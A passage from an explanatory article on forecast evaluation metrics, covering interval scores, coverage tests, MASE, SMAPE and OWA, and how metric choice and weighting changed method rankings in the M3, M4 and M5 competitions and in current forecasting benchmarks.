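| Adjusted, 10% too narrow | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 0.028 | 9.56 |

Overall coverage doesn't distinguish the constant interval from the correctly adjusted one. It also ranks the constant interval ahead of the narrow adjusted one, even though the narrow one's interval score is 23% better.

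Any intervals that contain 95% of outcomes in the long run have a perfect ACD, but the interval score is best when the bounds are the right quantiles in every period, given what the forecaster could know at the time.

In volatile periods, the constant interval scores 14.88 and the correctly adjusted one scores 14.03. In calm periods, they score 9.87 and 4.68. About 86% of the gap therefore comes from calm periods, when the constant interval almost never misses, so an analyst who investigated only the misses would overlook most of the problem.

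The better-informed forecaster's advantage doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) compares forecasters who make ideal use of what they know, one of whom knows everything the other does and more. Under a strictly consistent score, the better-informed forecaster has the better expected score unless the extra information never changes the forecast.

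The remedy is to calculate coverage separately for groups of forecasts. *Error measures* describes a chi-squared test for coverage, which takes the squared difference between the observed and expected number of hits, divides it by the expected number, and does the same for misses. A total above 3.84 is evidence of wrong coverage at the usual 5% level. With 100 forecasts for each kind of period, the constant interval would typically have 100 hits in the calm periods and 90 in the volatile ones, where 95 are expected. Both groups give

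5² / 95 + 5² / 5 = 5.26,

so both fail. Pooling them gives 190 hits out of 200, exactly the expected number, and a test statistic of zero. (The test assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful for several steps forecast from one origin.)

The groups have to be based on something known when the forecast was made, such as recent volatility or the month. Grouping by outcome makes good forecasts look biased. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows this for supermarket sales. A product with an expected demand of two units will sometimes sell none. If an analyst looks only at products that sold nothing, all their forecasts were above zero, so the forecasts look too high even if the probabilities were exactly right. If the analyst looks only at the best sellers, the forecasts look too low.

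### When the metrics must agree

If one method's point forecast always lies between the outcome and the other method's forecast, it wins on every metric that increases as a forecast moves away from the outcome in either direction. These metrics include MASE, squared error, pinball loss and, for positive data, SMAPE. The weight given to each series doesn't matter, because the method is at least as good on every forecast. Competing methods rarely meet this condition.

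A more realistic condition is that the methods' errors have the same shape and differ only in size. Suppose both methods have normal errors centred on zero, and each gives intervals that correctly reflect its own errors. The expected interval score is then 5.9 times the expected absolute error on every series. Because MASE and MSIS divide by the same scale, a method's average MSIS is also 5.9 times its average MASE. Apart from chance, the two metrics therefore rank the methods the same way, even if each method is more accurate on some of the series. The same holds if both methods' errors share another shape, although the ratio may not be 5.9.

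SMAPE weights the errors differently, so it can rank the two methods differently. If the errors are small relative to the level of the series, the rankings are sure to agree when the same method has the smaller errors on every series. With P and Q, each method was better on one series, so agreement was not guaranteed.

Two metrics can rank forecasts differently even when they reward the same target. The absolute error of the logarithms, |ln(f / y)|, rewards the median, as MASE does, but P scores better on it (0.096 against Q's 0.170), while Q scores better on MASE.

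Patton showed that all consistent scores for one target must agree when the forecasts come from correctly specified models and one forecaster's information includes all of the other's. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) restates this result and adds that errors in estimated parameters alone can make the scores disagree. The constant and correctly adjusted intervals meet these conditions, so any consistent score for their quantiles would favour the adjusted ones. Real methods almost never meet them, because every model is an approximation with estimated parameters.

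Researchers have therefore looked for comparisons that hold under every consistent score. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) describes one method as dominating another if it does better under all of them. There are infinitely many such scores to check, but Ehm and colleagues (2015) show in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that they are all built from simple ones.

For the median, each simple score belongs to a threshold and charges a forecast if it falls on the opposite side of that threshold from the outcome. One can think of the threshold as a yes-or-no decision, such as hiring extra staff if sales will exceed 26. Every consistent score for the median is a weighted combination of these charges. For P and Q, the thresholds that matter are those where only one of them is wrong:

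| Thresholds | Wrong method | Weight under absolute error | Weight under log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 28 | Q | 4 | 0.154 |
| 1,004 to 1,010 | P | 6 | 0.006 |

Absolute error gives every unit on the number line the same weight, so P's range of wrong decisions counts for more than Q's, and Q scores better. Log error gives much more weight to units near zero, so P scores better. Neither method is better on both metrics, and we can't choose between them using theory about medians, because the choice depends on which decisions matter to the user.

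With real data, one forecast can appear to outperform another across all consistent scores by luck. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles with the Extremal Consistent Loss Functions* (2017) proposes a statistical test of whether it actually does.

### Should one forecast face several point metrics?

Published comparisons often score the same point forecasts with several metrics, on the assumption that a good method should do well on all of them. Kolassa disputed this assumption in a commentary on M4, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020). He repeated the argument in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a large review by Petropoulos and colleagues, writing that evaluating one point forecast with several metrics "usually makes no sense". Researchers still disagree about this, and earlier in the same review Panagiotelis recommends "a diverse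 set of error metrics".

Kolassa points out that each metric has its own best forecast, so a forecast that is ideal for one is usually not ideal for another. A bad score on the second metric may therefore not reflect how well the forecaster understood the future.

Forecasting the roll of a fair die shows this. *Error measures* gives the expected MAPE of several forecasts, using an example from Kolassa and Martin, and the other columns follow from the same six outcomes.

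| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 52 | 59.8 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 61 | 47.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.92 | 1.50 | 71 | 47.1 |
| 4 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 81 | 46.2 |

Suppose two forecasters know that a six-sided die is fair, which is all anyone can know about the next roll. The best forecast still depends on the metric. It is 3.5 under squared error, anything from 3 to 4 under absolute error, 2 under MAPE and 4 under SMAPE. If one forecaster reports 2 and the other reports 3.5, the forecast of 3.5 ranks higher under squared error but lower under MAPE, even though both forecasters have the same information.

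Kolassa concludes that users should decide which feature of the distribution they need, then choose a metric that rewards it and train the method accordingly. Hewamalage and colleagues report that he, like Gneiting, also argues that an evaluation with several metrics needs a separate forecast for each. Tichy calls it "perfectly honest" to pick the best number for a metric that the evaluator has announced, since the underlying distribution stays the same.

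Fildes and Makridakis had already objected to this kind of matching in 1988. They argued that a single forecast has many uses, so tailoring it to one loss function is impractical, and that there was little evidence that tailoring would change how methods compare. The shop owner might use the January forecast to set the stock order, the staff rota and the cash budget, and a forecast error would have different costs in each. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that Kolassa's argument fails if the application requires one forecast to do reasonably well on several metrics.

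There is also evidence that the conflict between metrics is often mild in practice. In large samples, many different metrics agreed on which methods were most consistently the best, and training on one metric while scoring with another made little difference to accuracy. Bermúdez and others found that an exponential smoothing model trained on a mixture of MAPE, absolute error and squared error did better overall than one trained on a single metric, even when scored on only one of the three.

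Both sides can be right, because the distance between the best forecasts depends on how uncertain the outcome is. For a lognormal distribution with a median of 100, they are:

| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Best under squared error | Best under absolute error and SMAPE | Best under MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.5 | 100 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 113.3 | 100 | 77.9 |
| 1 | 164.9 | 100 | 36.8 |

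In the first row, a method's skill will usually matter far more than which of these numbers it aims for, and the metrics should mostly agree. In the last row, the best forecast under squared error is more than four times the best one under MAPE. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) plots a volatile lognormal series of this kind, where the best forecasts are about 4.5 under squared error, 2.5 under absolute error and 1 under MAPE.

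Kolassa's objection is therefore weak against using SMAPE and MASE together on positive, roughly lognormal series, where both reward the median. If they disagree there, different weights are the more likely reason. The objection is much stronger when a comparison combines MASE with MAPE or squared error on volatile data, and strongest for intermittent demand.

Intermittent demand is also where a second metric is most useful as a sanity check. For the spare part that sells 10 units in 40% of months, always forecasting zero gives the best MASE. But its expected squared error is 40, against 24 for forecasting the mean of 4, so an analyst who compared both metrics would see that the MASE winner may be useless for planning stock. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) accepts several scores in parallel only if they all have the same target. That rule makes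 sense for ranking methods, but here it would exclude squared error, which exposes the problem because its target is different.

*Error measures*, the chapter Kolassa co-wrote, is less strict than his commentary. It suggests considering several metrics while remembering that they reward different forecasts. On that reading, a poor result on a second metric is a reason to look at the forecasts. Counting how many metrics each method wins would be a mistake, because a method can win just by targeting the quantity that a metric rewards. In the die table, for example, the forecaster who says 2 wins on MAPE but knows no more than the others.

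## How the metrics ranked methods in the M4 competition

M4 ran from January to May 2018. Its organisers, led by Makridakis, gave entrants 100,000 series from business, economics, finance, industry and demography, without names or dates. They withheld the last values of each series as test data. Every value is positive, so SMAPE's problems with zero and negative outcomes did not arise.

| Frequency | Series | Steps to forecast | Share of all series | Share of all forecast values |
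|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 23.0% | 10.8% |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 24.0% | 15.0% |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 48.0% | 67.6% |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Every series had the same weight in the averages. If the organisers had averaged over all forecast values instead, the weight of the yearly series would have dropped from 23% to 11%.

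The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports 248 participants, of whom 50 completed the task. The organisers scored 49 valid sets of point forecasts and added 12 methods of their own, for a total of 61 methods in the full report, *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). Only 20 entrants submitted valid prediction intervals, so the interval ranking compares far fewer methods.

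### How OWA combines the two point metrics

M4 ranked point forecasts by OWA, which compares a method's SMAPE and MASE with those of the benchmark Naive2, a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. For each series, Naive2 tests at the 10% significance level whether values one season apart are correlated. If they are, it divides out the seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value and multiplies the pattern back in.

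Across all 100,000 series, Naive2 had a SMAPE of 13.564 and a MASE of 1.912. Card, the entry that Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020) describe in *Card forecasts for M4*, had 11.924 and 1.627. Its OWA is therefore

½ × (11.924 / 13.564 + 1.627 / 1.912) = ½ × (0.879 + 0.851) = 0.865.

OWA averages each metric over all series before dividing by Naive2's average, because dividing series by series would mean dividing by zero wherever Naive2 was exactly right. Card's two scores were on average 13.5% lower than Naive2's. Unlike a MASE below 1, an OWA below 1 means that a method did better than Naive2.

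According to Makridakis and colleagues, earlier competitions had used several metrics without agreement on their strengths and weaknesses, so the organisers averaged two popular ones, SMAPE and MASE, hoping to be more objective. Averaging the raw values would have given MASE little influence, since SMAPE values are about seven times as large.

After the division, one point of SMAPE counts as much as 1.912 / 13.564 = 0.141 points of MASE. This ratio depends only on the benchmark's scores, not on how much harm errors do, and it can change close rankings. Jaganathan and Prakash's entry was 0.150 better than Pawlikowski's on SMAPE and 0.024 worse on MASE, and it finished fourth, just behind Pawlikowski's. The two entries would have swapped places if a point of SMAPE had been worth more than 0.16 points of MASE.

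### Where SMAPE and MASE disagreed

The winning entry combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, as Smyl (2020) explains in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*. The runner-up, by Montero-Manso and colleagues, used machine learning to choose weights for a combination of eight methods. The sixth-placed entry, which Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020) describe in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, took the median of four standard models. The organisers' first results paper, *The M4 Competition* (2018), gives these scores for the top six, with ranks in brackets:

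| Entry | SMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 11.374 (1) | 1.536 (1) | 0.821 (1) |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 11.720 (3) | 1.551 (3) | 0.838 (2) |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 11.845 (5) | 1.547 (2) | 0.841 (3) |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 11.695 (2) | 1.571 (6) | 0.842 (4) |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 11.836 (4) | 1.554 (4) | 0.843 (5) |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 11.887 (6) | 1.565 (5) | 0.848 (6) |

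Smyl's entry won on both SMAPE and MASE. The next five were so close on OWA that small disagreements between the two metrics affected their order. Jaganathan and Prakash would have been second if M4 had used only SMAPE, and sixth if it had used only MASE.

A larger reversal occurred further down the list. Waheeb's entry had a SMAPE of 12.15, better than Ibrahim's 12.20 and Kull's 12.50. But its OWA was 0.894, worse than Ibrahim's 0.880 and Kull's 0.888, because its MASE was about 4% higher than theirs. Splitting SMAPE by frequency suggests why:

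| SMAPE | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waheeb | 14.78 | 10.06 | 12.77 | 4.04 | 12.15 |
| Ibrahim | 13.68 | 10.09 | 13.32 | 4.75 | 12.20 |

Waheeb's forecasts were better for monthly series and worse for yearly ones. Monthly series contribute most to the average SMAPE, and yearly series to the average MASE.

### How much each frequency counts

Castle and colleagues list Card's scores by frequency. Multiplying each score by that frequency's share of the series gives its contribution to the overall average.

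| Frequency | Share of series | Share of Card's SMAPE | Share of Card's MASE | Share of Card's MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23.0% | 26.8% | 46.1% | 45.8% |
| Quarterly | 24.0% | 20.1% | 17.1% | 15.6% |
| Monthly | 48.0% | 51.4% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Weekly | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Daily | 4.2% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Hourly | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Card's yearly MSIS of 30.20 contributes 0.23 × 30.20 = 6.95 to its overall MSIS of 15.18. Reducing all yearly errors by 10% would lower the average MASE by 4.6% but the average SMAPE by about 2.7%.

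Yearly series have a large effect on average MASE and MSIS because both metrics divide by the series' average change over one year, while the forecasts go six years ahead and many of the series are growing. For monthly series, the metrics divide by the average change over 12 months and the forecasts go 18 months ahead, so the average MASE is lower, at 0.93 compared with 3.26 for yearly series.

The metrics differ most on daily series, whose share of total MASE is eight times their share of total SMAPE. Most of these series are financial, and their daily changes are small compared with their level, which keeps SMAPE low. Their MASE is high because M4 divided errors over a 14-day horizon by the average one-day change. On a random walk with normal steps, the best possible forecast would have a MASE of about 2.6 over 14 days, compared with the 3.28 that Card scored on the daily series.

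Entrants knew how many series there were of each frequency and planned accordingly. Smyl concentrated on the "three big" subsets (yearly, quarterly and monthly), which make up 95% of the data, and acknowledges that the method did less well on daily and weekly series. *M4 forecasting competition* re-ranks the methods with equal weight on each of the six frequencies, which puts Pawlikowski's team first, Montero-Manso's second and Smyl third. For weekly, daily and hourly series together, Pawlikowski's SMAPE was 3.37 and Smyl's 4.01. The drawback of equal weights is that each weekly series counts as much as 134 monthly ones. They would suit the few people who forecast all six kinds of data equally often.

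Smaller reversals also appear within a single frequency. After the competition, Castle and colleagues tested two new methods on the M4 data. THIMA.log extrapolates half of a series' average growth and corrects for the latest error. Cardt averages THIMA.log with the two methods behind Card and refines the result. On yearly data, Cardt had the better SMAPE (13.50 against 13.55), but THIMA.log had the better MASE (3.05 against 3.09). The reversal could arise because the metrics weight individual yearly series differently, since a longer history raises the MASE of a growing series. It could also arise because one method forecasts too low more often than the other.

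Petropoulos and Svetunkov compared the median of their four models' forecasts with each model's own forecasts at each frequency. On hourly data, the automatic ARIMA model was 4.3% worse than the median on SMAPE but 3.9% better on MASE. Only 414 series were hourly, so this result had almost no effect on the overall ranking. But for someone choosing between these two methods to forecast hourly electricity demand, the choice would depend on the metric.

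### Point forecasts against intervals

Smyl's entry also ranked first on MSIS, and Montero-Manso's was again second. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) reports that the organisers' own exponential smoothing model, ETS, came fourth. The table shows eight methods with both scores available.

| Method | OWA | OWA rank | MSIS | MSIS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 0.821 | 1 | 12.23 | 1 |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 0.838 | 2 | 14.33 | 2 |
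| Fiorucci and Louzada | 0.843 | 5 | 15.70 | 5 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 0.848 | 6 | 15.98 | 6 |
| Card | 0.865 | 9 | 15.18 | 3 |
| Roubinchtein | 0.876 | 12 | 16.51 | 7 |
| Ibrahim | 0.880 | 13 | 20.20 | 9 |
| ETS (organisers) | about 0.91 | below 17th | between 15.18 and 15.70 | 4 |

The rank correlation between OWA and MSIS for these eight methods is 0.64, or 0.89 without ETS. Both figures come from a small group of mostly strong methods, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the field. The top methods did well on both point forecasts and intervals, but ranking well on one did not guarantee ranking well on the other. For example, at least 17 entries had better point forecasts than ETS, but only three had better intervals.

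Card's third place on MSIS also depends on how the yearly series are weighted. A comparison with Petropoulos and Svetunkov's intervals shows this:

| MSIS | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 30.20 | 9.85 | 9.49 | 26.32 | 15.18 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 35.95 | 9.89 | 8.23 | 27.78 | 15.98 |

Card's MSIS was 16% better than Petropoulos and Svetunkov's on yearly series and 15% worse on monthly ones, of which there are twice as many. Card still won overall because its yearly lead was almost six points, while its monthly deficit was little more than one. If we instead combine the ratios of the two scores at each frequency in a geometric mean, weighted by the number of series, Petropoulos and Svetunkov come out 2.5% ahead.

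### Coverage in M4

Makridakis and colleagues found that, averaged across the methods, the 95% intervals for yearly data covered only 80% of outcomes. Petropoulos and Svetunkov's intervals covered 78% of yearly outcomes, 89% of quarterly ones and 92% of monthly ones. Yearly series are often short, which makes it hard to estimate uncertainty, and the forecasts go six years ahead. Castle and colleagues found that the errors of a model fitted to the yearly and quarterly series had fatter tails than a normal distribution, probably because of occasional breaks in the series.

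On yearly data, Petropoulos and Svetunkov's MASE was only 3% worse than Smyl's (3.08 against 2.98), but their MSIS was 50% worse (35.95 against 23.90). Under-coverage can account for much of the MSIS gap. With normal errors, an interval that covers 78% of outcomes instead of 95% has an expected score 43% worse than the correct interval's. A 3% larger error raises that to about 48%.

The two best entries had coverage very close to the 95% target, with ACDs of 0.002 and 0.010. Two others had MSIS values of almost exactly 22.7 but ACDs of 0.120 and 0.049. The first must have covered 83% of outcomes, because coverage can't exceed 100%, and wider intervals would probably have improved its MSIS. The second covered either 90.1% or 99.9%, so its intervals may have been either too narrow or too wide.

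The ratio of MSIS to MASE was 8.0 for Smyl, 9.3 for Card and 10.2 for Petropoulos and Svetunkov. All three are above the 5.9 expected from ideal forecasts with normal errors. But if errors followed a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, ideal forecasts would have a ratio of 8.0. Smyl's ratio is consistent with well-placed bounds and fat-tailed errors, while the other two suggest room to improve the intervals.

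### How entrants fitted their methods to the metrics

Smyl trained one model for point forecasts and another for prediction intervals at each of the six frequencies. Each interval model produced both bounds at once, and Smyl trained it to minimise MSIS without the denominator. Smyl left out the denominator because the method had already divided each series by its current level and seasonal pattern.

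Smyl first planned to minimise the absolute error for the point forecasts, which corresponds to pinball loss at τ = 0.5. In tests on held-back data, the forecasts tended to be too high, so Smyl lowered τ to between 0.45 and 0.49 for every frequency except yearly. If errors are normal, moving from the median to the 45% quantile lowers a forecast by 0.13 standard deviations, and moving to the 49% quantile lowers it by 0.03. Smyl did not make a similar correction to the intervals, and outcomes fell below the lower bound more often than they exceeded the upper one.

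Smyl blamed the upward bias on the network's use of logarithms. Training on logarithms also made the loss resemble SMAPE more than MASE, since small errors in the logarithm are nearly proportional to SMAPE. This may explain why Smyl's lead over the next-best entry was 2.7% on SMAPE but only 0.7% on MASE.

Doornik and colleagues, who submitted Card, also tuned their intervals to MSIS. They held back the last part of each series, tried different widths and kept those with the lowest MSIS. On yearly data, 90% intervals scored slightly better than 95% ones, so the team submitted 90% intervals for every frequency. They discovered only afterwards that 90% intervals didn't score better at the other frequencies.

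The team had also changed how quickly the intervals widened. In the standard formula for their type of model, the forecast's standard deviation at step h is proportional to

√(1 + ρ² + … + ρ^(2(h−1))),

where ρ measures how strongly each value depends on the previous one. The resulting intervals were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead. The team therefore replaced this expression with 1 + ρ + … + ρ^(h−1). For ρ = 0.9, the interval at step six is then 4.7 times as wide as at step one, instead of 1.9 times.

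This worked on M4 but had no theoretical basis for long series. After the competition, Castle and colleagues went back to the standard formula and added an extra width that grows with the horizon and shrinks as the history gets longer. They also switched to 95% intervals calculated from a Student t distribution. For quarterly, monthly and weekly series, they averaged the results from two versions of the model.

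| Version of Card | OWA | Yearly MSIS | Monthly MSIS | Overall MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 0.865 | 30.20 | 9.49 | 15.18 |
| Updated | 0.864 | 26.50 | 8.12 | 13.31 |
| Cardt | 0.849 | 25.77 | 8.09 | 13.10 |

The update changed the point forecasts very little, so OWA barely moved, but MSIS fell by 12%. That would have been enough for second place in M4. Much of the improvement probably came from the new width formula, since the switch from 90% to 95% intervals would lower MSIS by only about 6% if errors were normal. Cardt then improved the point forecasts, which lowered OWA by 1.7% and MSIS by 1.6%. (The comparison with the M4 entries is slightly unfair, because the team developed both new versions after the competition had ended.)

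A method could rank well without being tuned to the metrics. Petropoulos and Svetunkov used the default settings of their software, which minimise the one-step-ahead squared error, and still ranked sixth on both OWA and MSIS. They see this as a limitation and suggest that estimating the models by minimising OWA and MSIS directly could improve the results. The gain for the point forecasts may have been limited, since their OWA was only 0.010 worse than that of the second-placed method. The intervals had more room to improve, since their coverage on the yearly series was 17 percentage points below target.

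### How firm the ranking is

Chance could have affected the order even with 100,000 series, because the series are not independent. Many cover the same economies and may share the same recessions. Castle and colleagues moved the forecast origin through the last twelve years of yearly data in M3 and M4 and measured the average accuracy at each point. Average accuracy varied about as much in M4, with 23,000 yearly series, as in M3, with 645. The ranking of methods also changed when the origin moved. They conclude that the ranking could be about as uncertain in M4 as in M3.

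In one of their tests on the yearly M3 data, removing just the last observation from every series reversed the ranking of two methods. With the full series, an improved version of the Theta method had a SMAPE of 16.00 and THIMA.log had 16.10. Without the last observation, THIMA.log had 15.61 and the Theta version had 15.91. M4 used a single origin for each series, so gaps as small as those between second and sixth place may not have held a year later.

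A method can also have a better average without winning by a wide margin on most series. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, a 2026 study, uses the Sharpe ratio from finance, dividing a method's average improvement over the benchmark by the standard deviation of that improvement across the 48,000 monthly series. For the leading methods, the ratio is 0.10 to 0.16 on MASE, with Smyl's the highest. If improvements were normally distributed, a method with a ratio of 0.16 would beat the benchmark on just 56% of series. On OWA, the ratios reach 0.42 because this combined measure varies less from series to series.

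The averages can also depend heavily on a minority of series with very large errors. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) reports that Egrioglu and Fildes criticised M4's ranking for this reason and recommended medians instead. They also saw little value in a combined ranking when different methods are best for different subsets. M4's organisers published separate results for each frequency, which would address the second objection.

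Medians are more problematic, especially for intervals. *Generative Regression with IQ-BART* (2025) compares a new method with several M4 entries, using only the first forecast step. The new method did not do particularly well on mean MSIS but had the second-best median. It also had the lowest MSIS on 37% of the series, a share that only Card exceeded. Card's 90% intervals may have helped it, because a slightly too narrow interval scores better than the correct one whenever the outcome falls inside both.

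Ranking by the median score would reward narrow intervals much too strongly. For an outcome drawn from a standard normal distribution, the interval with the best median score is ±0.67, which contains the outcome only half the time.

| Interval | Coverage | Median score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.67 | 50% | 1.35 | 13.3 |
| ±1.96 | 95% | 3.92 | 4.68 |

A correct 95% interval contains more than half of all outcomes, so its median score is its width. Narrowing the interval keeps improving the median until coverage drops to 50%, however large the penalties for the other outcomes become. An organiser who ranked 95% intervals by median MSIS would therefore encourage entrants to submit 50% intervals. Medians are still useful for checking whether a few series determine a method's average, as long as the ranking uses the mean.

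## Rankings in other competitions and in current benchmarks

The organisers of the M3 competition (2000) favoured SMAPE for comparing methods on its 3,003 series. Hyndman later recalculated SMAPE for seven of the entries and added MAPE and MASE. He also included three methods from his own software: automatic exponential smoothing (ETS), an automatic ARIMA model, and a hybrid that averages their forecasts. Ranks are in brackets.

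| Method | SMAPE | MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 (1) | 1.39 (1) | 17.42 (2) |
| Hybrid | 12.77 (2) | 1.40 (2) | 17.68 (3) |
| ForecastPro | 13.06 (3) | 1.47 (6) | 18.00 (5) |
| ETS | 13.07 (4) | 1.43 (4) | 17.69 (4) |
| ForecastX | 13.09 (5) | 1.42 (3) | 17.35 (1) |
| Automatic ARIMA | 13.57 (6) | 1.45 (5) | 18.72 (7) |
| BJ automatic | 13.72 (7) | 1.54 (8) | 19.13 (8) |
| Autobox2 | 13.82 (8) | 1.51 (7) | 18.23 (6) |
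| Autobox1 | 15.20 (9) | 1.69 (10) | 20.36 (10) |
| Autobox3 | 15.46 (10) | 1.57 (9) | 19.31 (9) |

Theta and the hybrid are first and second on both SMAPE and MASE, but the lower ranks differ more. The rank correlation is 0.89 between SMAPE and MASE, 0.93 between MASE and MAPE, and 0.82 between SMAPE and MAPE.

ForecastPro, a commercial package, drops from third on SMAPE to sixth on MASE. Part of that drop means little, because only 0.03 points of SMAPE separate third place from fifth. The comparison with automatic ARIMA is more informative, because ForecastPro is about 4% better on both percentage metrics but 1% worse on MASE. The metrics weight each series differently, which could explain this disagreement, as with methods P and Q.

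ForecastX ranks first on MAPE but trails Theta on the other two metrics. It may forecast lower values, which MAPE rewards. Autobox1 is 2% better than Autobox3 on SMAPE but 8% worse on MASE. A few very inaccurate forecasts could cause this, because only SMAPE has an upper limit.

### Why M5 changed its metrics

M5, held in 2020, used daily sales from the retailer Walmart. It had 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and most of them were intermittent. Adding totals by product, department, store, state and other groupings brought the number to 42,840 series at 12 levels.

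On such data MASE can reward forecasting zero, so M5 scored point forecasts with RMSSE, for which the best forecast is the mean.

Means also sum to the mean of the total, which matters when a competition asks for forecasts of both products and their totals. Suppose 100 spare parts each sell 10 units in 40% of months and none in the rest, independently of one another. Each part has a median of 0, so the medians sum to 0, although the median of total sales is about 400. The means are 4 units each and sum to 400, the mean of total sales.

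For uncertainty, M5 replaced the single 95% interval with nine quantiles: the median and the ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. It scored each quantile with pinball loss, divided by the series' average in-sample day-to-day change.

A single interval gives little information about an intermittent series. If a part sells either 0 or 10 units a month, the correct 95% interval runs from 0 to 10 whether the part sells in 5% of months or in 90%. The 75% quantile is 0 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a score that includes this quantile can penalise a forecaster who confuses the two cases.

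In *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) argue that almost all known metrics rank methods incorrectly on intermittent demand, and they propose several new metrics.

M5's other innovation was to weight series by their recent dollar sales. Each of the 12 levels had the same total weight, divided among its series in proportion to those sales. The top level contains only one series, total sales, which therefore counted as much as all 30,490 product-level series combined. The nine highest levels contain only 154 series but had 75% of the weight.

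Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, tested how repeatable the resulting ranking was. They split the product-level series into two halves, ranked the leading entries on each half, and correlated the two rankings. The table shows averages over 76 such splits. "By level" means each level had equal weight, and "pooled" means each series had equal weight.

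| Metric | By level, top 5 | By level, top 50 | Pooled, top 5 | Pooled, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAPE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MASE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RMSSE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RMSSE weighted by sales (M5) | 0.29 | 0.56 | | |

The weights made more difference than the metric. Under M5's own score, the order of the top five on one half did not predict their order on the other half well, even though each half had more than 15,000 product-level series. When every series counted equally, all three metrics gave almost the same ranking on both halves. But total sales then had almost no influence, which would not suit a retailer that uses the forecasts to set a budget.

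A ranking can also be repeatable without being useful. The same study points out that listing methods alphabetically would give a perfectly stable ranking. On intermittent data, SMAPE could favour forecasts of zero just as consistently.

### What current benchmarks measure

Since M5, much of the attention has moved to forecasting models pretrained on large collections of series. Users apply these models to new series without further training.

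*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) benchmarks forecasting models on 144,000 series from 23 datasets. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes it as the field's "de facto leaderboard". Each of its 97 test cases combines a dataset, a frequency and a horizon. The benchmark scores point forecasts with MASE and predictive distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

M4 supplies about 69% of GIFT-Eval's series but only six of its 97 test cases. Since the benchmark combines results across cases, M4's 359 weekly series count as much as its 48,000 monthly ones.

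A newer benchmark, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), has 100 tasks, including 46 in which models can use additional information such as prices, promotions or weather. It also uses MASE for point forecasts. For probabilistic forecasts, it uses the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which adds up pinball losses at nine levels, from 10% to 90%, and divides the sum by the same in-sample scale as MASE.

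The two benchmarks' probabilistic metrics weight series differently. Shchur and colleagues list GIFT-Eval among the benchmarks that use weighted quantile loss, a relative of CRPS. Weighted quantile loss adds up the pinball losses of all series in a dataset before dividing by the size of the outcomes, so series with large values dominate. SQL scales each series separately, as MASE does, so the weights of series within a task cannot explain why two models swap ranks between MASE and SQL. If they swap ranks between MASE and weighted quantile loss, the reason may be the weights, the quality of the models' quantiles, or both.

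SQL doubles the pinball loss, so its term for the 50% quantile is the scaled absolute error of the median. If a model reports its median as the point forecast, this term, one of nine in SQL, is the model's MASE. Some agreement between the two metrics is therefore likely.

The nine quantile levels in fev-bench run from 10% to 90%, so the widest interval they form is an 80% interval. Shchur and colleagues call the metrics in M4 and M5 equivalent to SQL. MSIS does have a similar form, since it is a multiple of the sum of two scaled pinball losses, but it uses the 2.5% and 97.5% levels. A model could therefore lead fev-bench even if its 95% intervals are badly placed.

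At least one current leaderboard still uses percentage errors. Synthefy's *MUSEval Leaderboard* reports MAPE alongside absolute and squared errors, and counts the datasets on which each model has the lowest MAPE. This count favours models that forecast low and gives no credit for a close second place.

### Three winners from the same scores

A benchmark with 100 tasks has to combine each model's 100 scores to produce one ranking. In the invented example below, each score is a model's error divided by a baseline's error on the same task, so lower is better and a score of 1 matches the baseline.

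| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Task 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Task 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Task 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Arithmetic mean | **0.90** | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | **0.64** | 1.11 |
| Average rank | 2.00 | 2.25 | **1.75** |

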